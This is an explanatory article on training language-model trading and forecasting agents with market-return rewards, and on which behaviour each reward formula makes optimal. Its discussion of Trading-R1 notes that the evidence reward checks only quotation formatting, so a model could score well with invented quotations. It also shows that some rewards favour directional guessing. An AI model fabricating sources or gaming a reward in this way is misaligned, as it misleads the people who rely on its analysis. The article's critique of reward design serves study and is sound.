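# Realized market returns as reinforcement learning rewards for language-model trading and forecasting agents

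## Market returns as a training signal for language models

A language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Developers often adapt such a model to finance by training it on examples that people have labelled. Some use market prices instead of human labels. The model makes a forecast or a trade, and a formula converts the subsequent price change into a score. The training program then uses that score to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine what it writes. A score computed from price changes or portfolio profit is called a market reward.

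### One trade and its outcome

For example, a model receives a company's recent share prices and the news about it up to that day. It writes a few paragraphs of reasoning and ends with the word "buy", "hold" or "sell". The share closes at $100 that day and at $104 ten trading days later.

The realized return is the percentage change in price over the period, here 4%, and nobody knows it until the period ends. The length of the period, here ten days, is the horizon. The calculation varies slightly between designs. In *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?*, Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026) take the logarithm of the price ratio and use each day's average price, weighted by trading volume, instead of the closing price. For a move from 100 to 104, the logarithm gives 3.9%, so using it makes little difference at this scale.

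Some of the 4% may come from the wider market rather than from pumps. If a broad stock index rose 3% over the same ten days, most shares rose with it, and the company's own contribution was nearer 1%. That 1% difference from the index, which serves as the benchmark, is the excess return. Work on language models mostly uses the term this way, but the economist William Sharpe, in *Mutual Fund Performance Measurement*, calls the difference from a benchmark the "differential return" and keeps "excess return" for the return above a risk-free instrument, such as a Treasury bill. A stricter measure, alpha, is the return left after subtracting what the portfolio's exposure to the market and other known risks would have earned.

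The model's three answers correspond to positions, with "buy" meaning a long position, "sell" a short one and "hold" no position. According to *Stock Purchases and Sales*, a guide from the SEC, the US securities regulator, a long position means owning the stock, and a short position generally means having sold a stock one does not own. The short seller borrows the share, sells it, and later buys it back to return it, which makes money if the price has fallen. Someone who shorted the pump maker at 100 and bought it back at 104 lost 4 dollars, plus any fees. Scored by excess return, buy earns +1, hold earns 0 and sell earns −1.

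This simplifies the design of *Trade-R1* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2026), in which a model picked a portfolio from all shares listed in mainland China. Its reward was the portfolio's return over the next ten days minus that of the CSI 300 index, with a charge of 0.15% for each purchase and each sale. The same charge would cut the reward for the pump trade from 1% to 0.7%.

Developers usually train on historical data instead of waiting for new returns. They choose a past date, show the model only what was available then, and look up the later price in a database. Testing usually works the same way, through a backtest, which simulates how a strategy would have performed on past data. Sun and colleagues trained on data from July 2024 to June 2025 and tested on the following four months. Using later months for the test matters because a strategy tested on the same months used to tune it will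 look better than it is. Developers do not always report whether they separated the data this way. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 80 language-model trading systems whose developers had tested them on trading outcomes, and found a chronological split in 50 of them and explicit trading costs in 47.

Profit alone also doesn't show how much returns varied along the way. The Sharpe ratio divides the average return above the risk-free rate by the volatility (standard deviation) of returns, and is usually stated per year. A strategy that earns 10% a year above the risk-free rate with a volatility of 20% has a Sharpe ratio of 0.5. The ratio can rank strategies differently from profit. In the Chinese test of Sun and colleagues, the model trained on market reward alone gained 37.6% with a Sharpe ratio of 3.03, while the index gained 17.9% with a higher ratio of 3.31. The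 test covered only four months of a rising market, which inflates both the returns and the Sharpe ratios.

### From a reward to a change in the weights

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and score. In the textbook account, as *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) gives it, an agent observes a state, chooses an action according to its policy and receives a reward. The aim is the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards,

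$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} r_t\right],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards count for less. (This literature calls the sum a "return" too. It has nothing to do with price returns.) For a language model, the policy is the model itself, seen as a rule that assigns probabilities to outputs given an input. One complete sampled attempt, with its reasoning, any tool calls and the final decision, is a rollout. The pump trade involves one decision and one reward, so the sum has a single term, and the best policy is simply the one whose answers earn the highest excess return on average.

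Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on given answers. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on a mathematical language model, describes supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with one equation, in which both change the probability of a text by an amount proportional to a coefficient. In supervised fine-tuning, somebody else has selected the text and the coefficient is always 1, so the model learns to imitate whatever it sees. In reinforcement learning, the model has sampled the text itself and the coefficient depends on the reward, which makes it positive for attempts to repeat and negative for attempts to avoid. To fine-tune on the pump example, a developer needs somebody's written analysis ending in "buy", while reinforcement learning needs only the later price. However, reinforcement learning can strengthen only what the model already writes occasionally, so it can't teach the model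 to answer "sell" if the model never does.

That is one reason developers often train on demonstrations first and then use reinforcement learning. Guo and colleagues trained their models on 3,631 demonstrations of how to investigate a stock, then on realized returns. They scored forecasts from 0 to 100, giving 0 for the wrong direction and otherwise more points the closer the forecast came to the size of the actual move. Their smaller model, with 8 billion weights, rose from 24.0 to 40.7 after the demonstrations and to 47.0 after reinforcement learning. Without the demonstrations, reinforcement learning raised it only to 25.3. For these tests, the researchers kept only cases where the evidence on the decision date supported the move that followed. On all 412 unscreened candidates from the latest test period, the trained 8-billion-weight model scored 25.9, below the 28.3 of a simple momentum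 rule based on past price trends. A model with 30 billion weights, trained the same way, scored 35.2.

Training updates the model using the advantage, which is how much better a rollout or step scored than a baseline, rather than the raw reward. This is because a reward of +1 is good if the alternatives scored 0 but poor if they scored +3. Algorithms differ mainly in where they get the baseline.

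Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* introduced, gets it by sampling several rollouts on the same input. With $G$ rollouts earning rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of rollout $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

Suppose the model answers the pump question eight times, the number Sun and colleagues used. If it says buy five times, hold once and sell twice, the mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.857.

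| Decision | Rollouts | Reward (excess return, %) | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy | 5 | +1 | +0.73 |
| Hold | 1 | 0 | −0.44 |
| Sell | 2 | −1 | −1.60 |

The update makes the text of the five buy rollouts more probable and the text of the other three less probable. Every token in a rollout, including the reasoning, gets that rollout's advantage. If all eight rollouts had ended in buy, each reward would have equaled the mean, every advantage would have been zero, and the date would have provided no training signal, regardless of how the share price moved.

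Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) predates GRPO. In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) designed it for tasks such as controlling simulated robots and playing video games. PPO usually takes its baseline from a critic, a second learned model that predicts the reward still to come. If the critic predicts 0.4 for the pump question, a buy that earns 1.0 has an advantage of 0.6, and one rollout is enough to compute it. The critic is typically about as large as the model being trained, and GRPO was designed to avoid needing this second model. However, a critic can help when a model makes many tool calls before it answers, because it can value each stage separately. Guo and colleagues improved their result from 40.7 to 47.0 with such a critic, but only to 41.4 with GRPO.

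Both algorithms limit how much one batch of outcomes can change the model. Schulman and colleagues divide each action's probability under the new policy by its probability under the old one, and clip this ratio in the training objective. With their suggested setting of 0.2, making a rewarded action more likely stops improving the objective once the action is 1.2 times as probable as before. GRPO keeps the clipping and adds a penalty for diverging from a reference copy of the model.

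### Why developers want market rewards

Human labels are expensive in finance because qualified labellers are expensive. In *FinSMART*, Iacovides, Zhou and Mandic (2026) note that an early model for judging the tone of financial text learned from about 4,000 labelled samples. For their own model, they collected 1,672 trading days of returns for each company in the S&P 500, or more than 800,000 daily outcomes. Only days with a usable news article can become training examples, but nobody had to rate them. In *FinGPT*, Yang, Liu and Wang (2023) had already proposed stock prices as a substitute for human feedback.

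Each trading day completes another set of ten-day periods, so a developer can retrain on last month's news and prices without commissioning new annotation. Iacovides and colleagues present this as a main advantage of their method.

Market returns are also more objective than human ratings. Two analysts may disagree about whether an article is good news for a company, but its closing share price is a matter of record. The reward still depends on which benchmark, cost assumptions and horizon someone chooses. Guo and colleagues use eight horizons, from one to 126 trading days, and the same purchase can look good over one horizon and bad over another.

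### The contrast with mathematics and code

Reinforcement learning has had its clearest successes with language models in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes the usual set-up for mathematics, in which a verifier gives a reward of 1 if the model's answer is equivalent to the correct one and 0 otherwise. Automated tests play a similar role for code. The reward can reinforce faulty reasoning that happens to reach a correct answer, but a correct answer stays correct and always earns the same reward.

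A market reward is just as checkable but much less stable. Sun and colleagues describe it as verifiable but random, and note that a positive return may come from luck. If a policy finds a kind of situation in which buying beats the index 55 times out of 100, with gains and losses of similar size, all 100 purchases are good decisions, but 45 of them earn a negative reward. A policy that flips a coin still earns a positive reward on about half its trades.

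The same thing happens in the pump maker example. One of the five buy rollouts correctly cited orders growing faster than costs. Another relied on a large contract that a different company with the same name had just won. Both earn +1 and have an advantage of +0.73, so the update strengthens both pieces of reasoning equally. Now suppose that a fire closes the factory on the sixth day and the share ends at 96. With the index still up 3%, each purchase earns −7, and training discourages the careful analysis along with the mistaken one. The two sell rollouts now have the highest advantage in the group, whatever their reasoning.

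Luck can determine the return on a single trade, but models are trained on thousands of decisions. It is reasonable to hope that unforeseeable events and lucky mistakes will roughly cancel over that many decisions, so that the remaining differences in reward reflect the quality of the decisions. The value of these rewards depends on whether a higher market reward does mean better judgement.

Training on market returns may fail to improve a model's decisions for several reasons. The predictable part of a stock's return is small compared with the unpredictable part, so the rewards are mostly noise. The reward can arrive long after the decision, and every step that led to the decision then shares a single score. A policy can also raise its average profit through luck or by taking more risk, without making better decisions. If the model's original training text extends past the decision date,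 it may already include the stock's later performance. Finally, a pattern that was profitable during training may stop being profitable when the market changes.

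## From FinGPT's price labels to profit rewards

Researchers use phrases such as "learning from stock prices" and "market feedback" for three different procedures. In the first, a later price supplies a label, the answer the model should have given, and the model learns to imitate it. This is supervised fine-tuning, even when its developers call it reinforcement learning. In the second, the model gives its own answer and a later price sets the reward. In the third, the model runs a portfolio for weeks or months and the reward is the profit after costs, so each trade depends on the ones before it.

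### FinGPT

FinGPT is an open-source project for adapting language models to finance. In its first paper, Yang and colleagues proposed two ways to use prices in training. One was to label each news item positive, negative or neutral based on the percentage price change that followed it, then fine-tune the model to output that label. The other was "Reinforcement Learning on Stock Prices", which would use prices in place of human feedback. They reported no experiments with either.

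In the follow-up, *Data-centric FinGPT*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) kept the name of the reinforcement learning proposal but carried out the labelling proposal. They collected 582,734 news items about companies in the S&P 500 and labelled each one positive if the company's stock rose by more than 2%, negative if it fell by more than 2%, and neutral otherwise. They do not state the period over which they measured the move. They used news up to 1 November 2021, about 80% of the total, for training and validation, and later news for testing. They trained with LoRA, a method that adds a small number of new weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, which kept the computing cost to about $262.

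At no point does this procedure sample the model's answers and score them. In an appendix, Liu and colleagues themselves describe the price movements as "labels for the fine-tuning of FinGPT", which is accurate. They compared the result with LLaMA, Meta's open model:

| Measure | LLaMA | FinGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all news | 0.450 | 0.481 |
| Accuracy on news with a positive or negative label | 0.063 | 0.188 |
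| Average simulated return | −0.1% | 9.5% |

The simulation bought a stock after a "positive" answer and shorted it after a "negative" one, closing each position after five days.

The accuracy figures are poor. FinGPT was right 19% of the time on news with a positive or negative label, while guessing at random between those two answers would be right about half the time. The most likely explanation is that both models answered "neutral" to most news, and that fine-tuning made FinGPT do so somewhat less often. Liu and colleagues note that sentiment analysis of news tends towards neutrality. The table doesn't separate wrong directions from "neutral" answers, so it can't show whether FinGPT was good at telling rises from falls.

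LLaMA's overall accuracy of 0.450 is also hard to reconcile with the appendix, where about 21% of the news has the neutral label. If the test news had the same share, LLaMA's accuracy could not have exceeded 0.26, even with every neutral item right. An accuracy of 0.450 requires at least 41% neutral items. Either the test period was much calmer than the rest of the data, or one of the figures is wrong.

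A gain of three percentage points over 117,089 test items is unlikely to be due to chance, although the items aren't fully independent, because articles about the same company on the same day share one price move. The gain shows that fine-tuning on price labels shifts a model's answers towards those labels, but it is weak evidence of forecasting ability. The 9.5% return adds little, because the table has no benchmark for the same period and a few trades may account for the average return of a model that mostly answers "neutral". Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that prices move for many reasons besides the news, and that their method may overfit to market trends.

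### Scoring every possible decision

With a 2% threshold, rises of 2.1% and 20% get the same label. A reward can reflect the size of the move, but for a single trade the two methods differ less than their names suggest.

In many reinforcement learning problems, the learner observes only the reward for the action it chose. If a website shows a visitor one advertisement, its operator can't observe whether the visitor would have clicked on another. The learner therefore has to explore by sometimes trying actions that look worse, in case they turn out better.

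A stock trade is different, provided it is too small to move the price. In the pump maker example, prices would have moved the same way whatever the model answered, so the price record gives the rewards of all three answers (+1, 0 and −1). The model never has to answer "sell" for the developer to know what selling would have earned. (This fails for a large fund whose own orders move the price, since nobody can look up the price that would have followed a different order.)

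If the reward of every decision $a$ is known, so is the expected reward of the policy $\pi$ on input $x$:

$$J = \sum_a \pi(a \mid x)\, r(a).$$

For a model that answers "buy" with probability 0.625, "hold" with 0.125 and "sell" with 0.25, this gives 0.375, which matches the average of the eight rollouts in the earlier table. If the model gave only a one-word answer, a training program could compute $J$ directly and adjust the weights to increase it, without sampling. This method would shift probability from "sell" and "hold" to "buy" even when all eight rollouts agree and GRPO gets no signal. If the model answers "buy" with probability 0.9, all eight agree 43% of the time.

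With only two possible answers, "buy" and "sell", and an excess return of $R$, the formula becomes

$$J = R\,\pi(\text{buy}) - R\,\pi(\text{sell}) = |R|\,\bigl(2\,\pi(\text{correct direction}) - 1\bigr).$$

Maximizing this means making the correct direction as probable as possible, with each example weighted by the size of the price change. That is very close to weighted classification, which a developer could do with FinGPT's method by keeping those sizes as weights.

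The two methods differ slightly because ordinary fine-tuning maximizes the logarithm of the probability of the correct label. In the earlier case where buying beats the index 55 times out of 100, fine-tuning on labels leads the model to match that frequency and answer "buy" 55% of the time, while the profit reward is highest if it answers "buy" every time. This is a reason to prefer labels for calibrated probabilities and rewards for trading decisions.

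### What reinforcement learning adds

The direct calculation stops working once the model reasons before it answers. The probability of "buy" is then a sum over every piece of reasoning $z$ that the model might write first:

$$\pi(\text{buy} \mid x) = \sum_z \pi(z \mid x)\,\pi(\text{buy} \mid x, z).$$

The training program has to sample from the possible texts because there are far too many to sum over. The price record gives the reward for each decision, but neither the record nor a label contains the analysis that would have led to that decision. Training therefore still requires exploring possible lines of reasoning, but not exploring the market.

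Tool use works similarly. Guo and colleagues' stock-forecasting models search for information about a company before giving a numerical forecast, and each search affects what they retrieve next. Researchers can run any query on a historical database afterward, but they can't run every possible series of queries.

Trades can also depend on one another. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GIFT*, write the daily reward of a running portfolio as

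$$r_t = a_t^{\top} y_t - c\,\lVert a_t - a_{t-1} \rVert_1 .$$

Here $a_t$ lists the fraction of the portfolio in each stock and in cash, $y_t$ lists the returns over the next holding period, and $c$ is the trading cost, 0.1% in the experiments. The last term adds up the sizes of the changes in these fractions since the day before. Moving a whole portfolio from cash into one stock changes two fractions by 100% each, so it costs 0.2%.

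Suppose the stock then rises by 0.15% and stays there. A portfolio that already holds the stock should keep it, while a portfolio in cash loses 0.05% by buying. The right decision today depends on yesterday's, so no single label for the day can be correct for both portfolios. The stock's returns don't depend on the model's trades, so a program can score any sequence of trades afterwards. But three choices a day for ten days give 59,049 possible sequences, and the model has to choose each trade before it knows the later prices.

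Wu and colleagues use this reward to train a separate numerical trader, and a language model only designs the trader's input features and extra reward terms. In *FinRL-DeepSeek* (Benhenda, 2025), a language model only scores news for the same kind of trader. Neither system trains the language model itself on market outcomes.

### From right-or-wrong feedback to market feedback

*Learning to Generate Explainable Stock Predictions using Self-Reflective Large Language Models* (Koa, Ma and colleagues, 2024) used reinforcement learning with a reward other than market returns. The model read summaries of five days of tweets about a stock, predicted whether the price would rise or fall the next day, and explained why. If the prediction was wrong, the researchers prompted a model to identify the mistake, and the prediction model tried again with that criticism in its input. Each time a later attempt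 succeeded, the researchers had a wrong and a right answer to the same question, both with explanations.

They used these pairs to train a reward model, which scores text, to give the right answer the higher score. PPO then trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write answers that the reward model scored highly. The price therefore affected training only by making an answer right or wrong, so a rise of 0.1% counted as much as a rise of 10%. The explanations are also suspect, because a model trained that "rise" was wrong can switch to "fall", the only other answer, and justify it without having learned anything new about the company.

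On the leading stock in each of 11 industries, accuracy was 44.1% without PPO and 50.1% with it. It reached 51.4% when the model wrote four answers and the reward model picked the best. As with FinGPT, a good part of the gain probably came from giving fewer "neutral" and "mixed" answers, which the researchers counted as wrong even though a coin toss between up and down would score 50%. The Matthews correlation coefficient, which accounts for the balance of right and wrong answers in both directions, is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. It rose from 0.014 without PPO to 0.030 for the full system. On days when the tweets contained useful information, accuracy was 54.4% and the coefficient was 0.099.

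Koa and colleagues came closer to a profit reward in a second task, in which a model divided money among stocks. In the PPO stage, they treated the more profitable of two proposed portfolios as the better answer.

Other researchers adopted the idea and called it market feedback. *Aligning LLMs with Human Instructions and Stock Market Feedback* (2024) cites evidence that ChatGPT's reading of market sentiment is related to later stock movements, and infers that returns can guide a model's training. Grover (2025), in *FinRLlama*, applied "Reinforcement Learning from Market Feedback" to a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The model gave each headline a sentiment score, which determined whether to take a long position, a short position or none. The reward compared the score, including its strength, with the later price movement, using closing prices three days ahead. Grover also describes the training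 as minimizing the difference between predicted signals and market outcomes, which sounds more like fitting labels.

FinRLlama won its task in a 2024 contest for financial reinforcement learning. Grover trained it on data from 2020–2022 and tested it on data from 2023. The average cumulative return stayed around zero for both the trained model and the original Llama. Training mainly reduced the spread in returns between the best and worst stocks.

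*Alpha-R1* (2025) uses GRPO to train a language model with 8 billion weights on the outcome of a backtest. The model selects factors, which are measurable characteristics of stocks that may predict returns. A linear model fitted to four years of past data then converts the selected factors into a predicted return for each stock. The developers kept this linear model fixed so that the reward would not shift during training. The reward therefore depends on both market prices and how well the chosen factors work in that linear model.

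### How Trading-R1 was built

*Trading-R1* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) combined price labels, imitation and reinforcement learning in one pipeline to train Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion weights. (Trade-R1, the portfolio model from the previous section, is a different system.) For one stock on one day, Trading-R1 receives 20,000 to 30,000 tokens of news, price indicators, company accounts, analyst ratings, insider trades and economic data. It writes an investment thesis and ends with one of five decisions, from "strong sell" to "strong buy".

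The data cover 12 large US companies and two index funds from January 2024 to May 2025. Xiao and colleagues made about 20 versions of each day's input for each asset by leaving out or reordering material, which gave them roughly 100,000 examples. There are far fewer different outcomes, because the examples come from only about 5,000 combinations of asset and day, and the periods used to score neighbouring days overlap.

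To label a day, they smoothed the prices and calculated returns over 3, 7 and 15 days. They divided each return by its recent volatility and combined the results:

$$s = 0.3\,\frac{R_3}{\sigma_3} + 0.5\,\frac{R_7}{\sigma_7} + 0.2\,\frac{R_{15}}{\sigma_{15}}.$$

If a stock gained 2%, 3% and 4% over the three periods, and the volatilities were 2%, 3% and 5%, the score would be 0.3 + 0.5 + 0.16 = 0.96. Dividing by volatility keeps the most volatile periods from getting most of the extreme labels.

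The label then depends on where the score ranks among all the scores for the same asset. The top 15% of days are labelled "strong buy", the next 32% "buy", then 38% "hold", 12% "sell" and 3% "strong sell". Xiao and colleagues chose this lopsided split because US stocks have tended to rise over the long run. However, 47% of days are labelled "buy" or "strong buy" even for a stock that fell throughout the period. The designer's choice of proportions therefore sets how optimistic the model becomes, and returns determine only which days get each label. Xiao and colleagues suggest that a firm could change the proportions to make the model buy more in sectors the firm prefers.

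The paper's text describes these as forward returns, measured from the decision date, but its printed algorithm compares each day's price with the price 3, 7 or 15 days earlier, which gives past returns. The text is probably right, since a label for a trading decision should reflect what happens after it. If the code followed the printed algorithm, the model would have been rewarded for recognizing a trend already visible in its input.

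Trading-R1 was trained in three stages, for structure, evidence and decision. Each stage began with supervised fine-tuning, continued with GRPO, and ended with further training on a selection of the model's own outputs. To create the fine-tuning texts, Xiao and colleagues asked OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini for a recommendation. OpenAI did not reveal these models' full reasoning, so the researchers had another model infer the steps that could have led to the recommendation and a smaller model expand those steps into a full thesis. The fine-tuning therefore taught Trading-R1 to imitate arguments written to fit an existing decision.

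In the structure stage, the reward favours five to seven sections of analysis with headings, bullet points, bold text and tables. In the evidence stage, it favours bullet points that contain an opinion, a quotation and a source. This was meant to reduce invented claims, but the published formula only checks for the formatting of a quotation and a source. It doesn't compare the quotation with the input, so an invented quotation in the right format would get the same reward as a real one.

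Market outcomes enter the reward in the decision stage, which compares the model's decision with the label. When the label is "buy", the reward is 1 for "buy", 0.75 for "strong buy", −1 for "hold", −1.5 for "sell" and −2 for "strong sell". This reward is computed from later prices, but it isn't profit, because a decision that matches the label earns 1 whether the stock went on to gain 3% or 30%, and trading costs don't affect it. The scores of all five decisions are also known in advance, so GRPO's contribution here is to train the several thousand tokens of analysis that come before the decision.

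Xiao and colleagues write that they penalize mistaken optimism more than mistaken pessimism, with −2.25 for predicting "strong buy" when the label is "strong sell" and −2 for the reverse. Their published reward table has these two numbers the other way round. Swapping the table's rows and columns would fix this but give the wrong penalties for "hold", so it is unclear which kind of error the training penalized more.

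The appendices also describe a reward much closer to profit, based on excess returns over a set horizon and including trading costs. An earlier version, Trading-R0, used this reward, but its training was unstable and it failed to produce reliable decisions. Xiao and colleagues blame the instability on mixing format and outcome rewards too early. So this failure doesn't show that excess returns make a bad reward.

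### Trading-R1's results

Xiao and colleagues backtested the model over June to August 2024, along with a version that had only fine-tuning and one that had only reinforcement learning. The table gives cumulative returns, with Sharpe ratios in brackets, and includes OpenAI's GPT-4.1, a general model without this training.

| Asset | Fine-tuning only | Reinforcement only | Trading-R1 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
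| Nvidia | 7.42% (2.72) | 3.27% (1.25) | 8.08% (2.72) | 3.15% (0.85) |
| Apple | −2.37% (−1.27) | 4.04% (1.14) | 5.82% (1.80) | 4.02% (1.24) |
| Microsoft | −0.24% (−0.64) | −0.18% (−0.81) | 2.38% (0.87) | 2.30% (0.97) |
| Amazon | 1.93% (0.36) | −0.05% (−0.29) | 5.39% (1.72) | 3.80% (1.15) |
| Meta | 2.52% (0.54) | −0.18% (−0.36) | 5.12% (0.86) | 5.63% (1.59) |
| S&P 500 fund | 1.78% (0.86) | 1.85% (1.00) | 3.34% (1.60) | 0.35% (−0.74) |

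The full model earned more than either partial version on all six assets, with an average return of 5.0%. Fine-tuning alone averaged 1.8% and reinforcement learning alone 1.5%, and each beat the other on three assets. This fits Guo and colleagues' result that their smaller model barely improved from reinforcement learning without demonstrations first. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the market reward. The full pipeline also trains the model on its own outputs that got the direction right, which is another way of using price labels, and this extra training may explain some of the improvement.

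GPT-4.1 averaged 3.2%, more than either partial version. It had a smaller maximum drawdown (the largest fall from a peak in the portfolio's value) than Trading-R1 on five of the six assets, although Xiao and colleagues say in their abstract that Trading-R1 had lower drawdowns than the general models. The comparison doesn't include a buy-and-hold return for each asset, so readers can't tell from the table whether any of these models did better than owning the stock.

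The Trading-R1 paper reports two Sharpe ratios for its model on Nvidia, 1.88 in the text and 2.72 in the table. The table also lists 2.72 for the version trained with fine-tuning alone, even though its return and drawdown are different, so a copying error is plausible. If 1.88 is correct, fine-tuning alone had the better risk-adjusted result, and reinforcement learning raised the return but raised volatility proportionally more.

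The test covers only three months, June to August 2024, and falls inside the period that the training data cover. Xiao and colleagues state that they excluded those months from training. But the model still trained on data from September 2024 to May 2025 for the same companies, with labels that depended on how each stock performed after the test had ended, which a trader in June 2024 could not have known.

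## What behaviour each reward formula makes optimal

A reward formula encourages the answer that earns the most reward on average, which we can work out by assuming the model already knows the odds. For example, suppose a stock will rise 5% with probability 0.55 and fall 5% with probability 0.45, so its expected return is 0.55 × 5% − 0.45 × 5% = 0.5%. The model has the same knowledge under every formula, so any difference in the best answer must come from the formula.

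*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) studied this problem for single-number forecasts by simulating a volatile asset price over 100,000 days and comparing three forecasters. One knew how the simulation worked and always forecast the true expected value. The other two knew nothing about it and repeated the same number every day. The "optimist" forecast 5 and the "pessimist" forecast 0.05. The informed forecaster had the lowest squared error by a wide margin, but the pessimist had a slightly lower absolute error (0.96 against the informed forecaster's 0.97), and the optimist had the lowest error as a fraction of the forecast (0.87 against the informed forecaster's 0.97).

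The informed forecaster had made no mistake. Forecasting the mean minimises average squared error, while forecasting the median minimises average absolute error, and in this simulation the median was less than half the mean. Gneiting concludes that whoever requests a forecast should either disclose the scoring formula in advance or name the quantity they want and use a formula that suits it. Reinforcement learning in effect discloses the formula, because training moves the model towards whatever answer scores best, even if the prompt asks for a different quantity.

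### Profit, wealth and volatility

The simplest market reward is profit. Let $a$ be the position as a fraction of the trader's capital (negative for a short position) and $R$ the return. The reward is $aR$ and its average is $a\,\mathbb{E}[R]$, which is linear in $a$. The best position is therefore the largest one allowed, long if the expected return is positive and short if it is negative. The best position is the same for an expected return of 0.01% as for one of 5%, and volatility makes no difference. With trading costs, it is best not to trade when the expected return is small, but otherwise the largest position is still best.

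Rewarding the logarithm of wealth gives a definite position size. If the stock moves up or down by a fraction $b$, with probability $p$ of a rise, the average reward is

$$p\log(1+ab) + (1-p)\log(1-ab),$$

which is highest at $a = (2p-1)/b$. Gamblers and investors know this as the Kelly criterion. For the example stock it gives 0.1/0.05 = 2, so the trader should borrow enough to hold twice their capital in the stock. If the odds were the same but the moves were 20%, the expected return would be four times as large and the best position only a quarter as large, at half the trader's capital. A model that could only choose between investing everything and nothing should then stay out, because the average reward for investing everything is very slightly negative.

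Developers can compute a Sharpe-type reward for a single trade or over a series of trades. The single-trade version divides the profit by the stock's recent volatility. That volatility is fixed on the decision date, so the best position is still the largest allowed, and the division only changes how much each date counts in training. The series version divides the average return by the standard deviation of the returns. Doubling every position leaves this ratio unchanged, apart from the effect of the risk-free rate, so the formula doesn't determine how much to invest overall. It does favour larger positions where the expected return is high relative to the variance, much as a log-wealth reward does.

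Over a short period, the second version can give a model a higher reward for missing a large gain than for making it. Suppose a portfolio gains 1%, 2%, 1% and 2% on four days. If it earns nothing on the fifth day, the average divided by the standard deviation is 1.60. If it gains 10% instead, the ratio is 0.93, because the standard deviation rises proportionally more than the average.

### How GRPO can change the best answer

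The simplest alternative is to reward direction only, with +1 for the right direction and −1 for the wrong one. The optimal answer is then the more probable direction, even when trading on it loses money on average. If a stock rises 1% with probability 0.6 and falls 3% with probability 0.4, its expected return is −0.6%, so the profit reward favours a short position while the direction reward favours buying.

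GRPO can turn the first of these rewards into the second. If the excess return in the pump maker example had been 10% instead of 1%, every reward would have been ten times as large, but the advantages would have been exactly the same. All rollouts on one date face the same price change, so dividing by the standard deviation of their rewards cancels its size:

$$A_i = \operatorname{sign}(R)\,\frac{a_i - \operatorname{mean}(a)}{\operatorname{std}(a)}.$$

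Without trading costs, training this way on profit is equivalent to training on direction. For the stock that rises 1% or falls 3%, the updates would on average push the model towards buying.

*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) found that when outcomes are random, dividing by the standard deviation of a group's rewards makes GRPO overestimate the advantage of overconfident probability forecasts, and models trained this way become overconfident. Without the division, the forecasts were calibrated. *AlphaBet* (2026), which describes an event-forecasting system, leaves the division out for this reason and generalizes the result. With the division, the best forecast matches the true probabilities only if the rewards in a group have the same spread under every possible outcome. Otherwise, the division can make forecasts too confident or too cautious, or shift probability from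 one answer to another.

### Rewards for buy, sell and neutral

Many designs sort price changes into classes. In FinSMART, the sentiment model of Iacovides and colleagues, a news article counts as positive if, on the day it appeared, the stock rose and beat the S&P 500 by more than 0.5 percentage points, negative if the stock fell and trailed the index by more than 0.5 points, and neutral otherwise. *AlphaQuanter* (Deng, Yan and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to research one stock with tools and then answer "buy", "sell" or "hold". It sorts price changes similarly, counting a move as large if it exceeds 1.5%.

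| Answer and outcome | FinSMART | AlphaQuanter |
|---|---|---|
| Right direction, large move | +2 | +1 |
| Wrong direction, large move | −1.5 | −1 |
| Neutral or hold, large move | −1 | −0.75 |
| Direction called, no large move | −1 | −0.5 |
| Neutral or hold, no large move | +0.1 | +1 |

Suppose a model can't tell whether a stock will rise or fall, and a large move has probability $m$, split equally between up and down. Under FinSMART's formula, the average rewards are

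$$\text{positive or negative:}\quad \tfrac{m}{2}(2 - 1.5) - (1-m) = 1.25m - 1,$$

$$\text{neutral:}\quad 0.1(1-m) - m = 0.1 - 1.1m.$$

Guessing a direction has a higher expected reward than answering "neutral" when $2.35m > 1.1$, which means the probability $m$ of a large move is above about 47%. The formula therefore rewards directional calls even when the model has no idea which way the stock will go. "Neutral" is the best answer only if the model expects a quiet day, so it doesn't indicate uncertainty about direction.

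Large moves by this definition are common. If a stock's daily excess return and the index's daily return are normally distributed around zero, with standard deviations of 1.5% and 1% respectively, a large move happens on about 66% of days. Guessing then earns −0.18 on average, and answering "neutral" earns −0.63. Training depends on the difference between these rewards, so it favours guessing even though both are negative.

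Iacovides and colleagues made the reward for a correct call larger than the penalty for a wrong one to keep the model exploring and stop it from collapsing into answering "neutral" most of the time. The concern is reasonable, since FinGPT probably did that. But the asymmetry has only a small effect, since raising the penalty for a wrong direction from −1.5 to −2 would move the threshold for guessing a direction from 47% to 52%. Removing the penalty of −1 for answering "neutral" before a large move would raise the threshold to 81%, so that penalty is the main incentive to guess.

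FinSMART trains with GRPO, which discourages guessing because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. The three answers earn −1, 0.1 and −1 on quiet days, and 2, −1 and −1.5 on days with a large move. The quiet-day rewards are closer together, so the division gives those days extra weight. For a model that currently gives the three answers equally often, this raises the threshold to roughly 72%, and the threshold changes as the mix of answers changes. The backtest further limits the harm from guessing because it always buys the top 35% of companies by sentiment and shorts the bottom 35%, so extra directional calls don't lead to extra trades.

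### AlphaQuanter's reward and results

For AlphaQuanter, the same calculation gives a threshold of two-thirds. If the measured return is roughly normal around zero, a move larger than the 1.5% cut-off becomes that likely once the return's standard deviation passes 3.5%. All five stocks in the study share this cut-off, so a model with no idea of direction would have more reason to guess on Tesla, which is more volatile, than on Microsoft.

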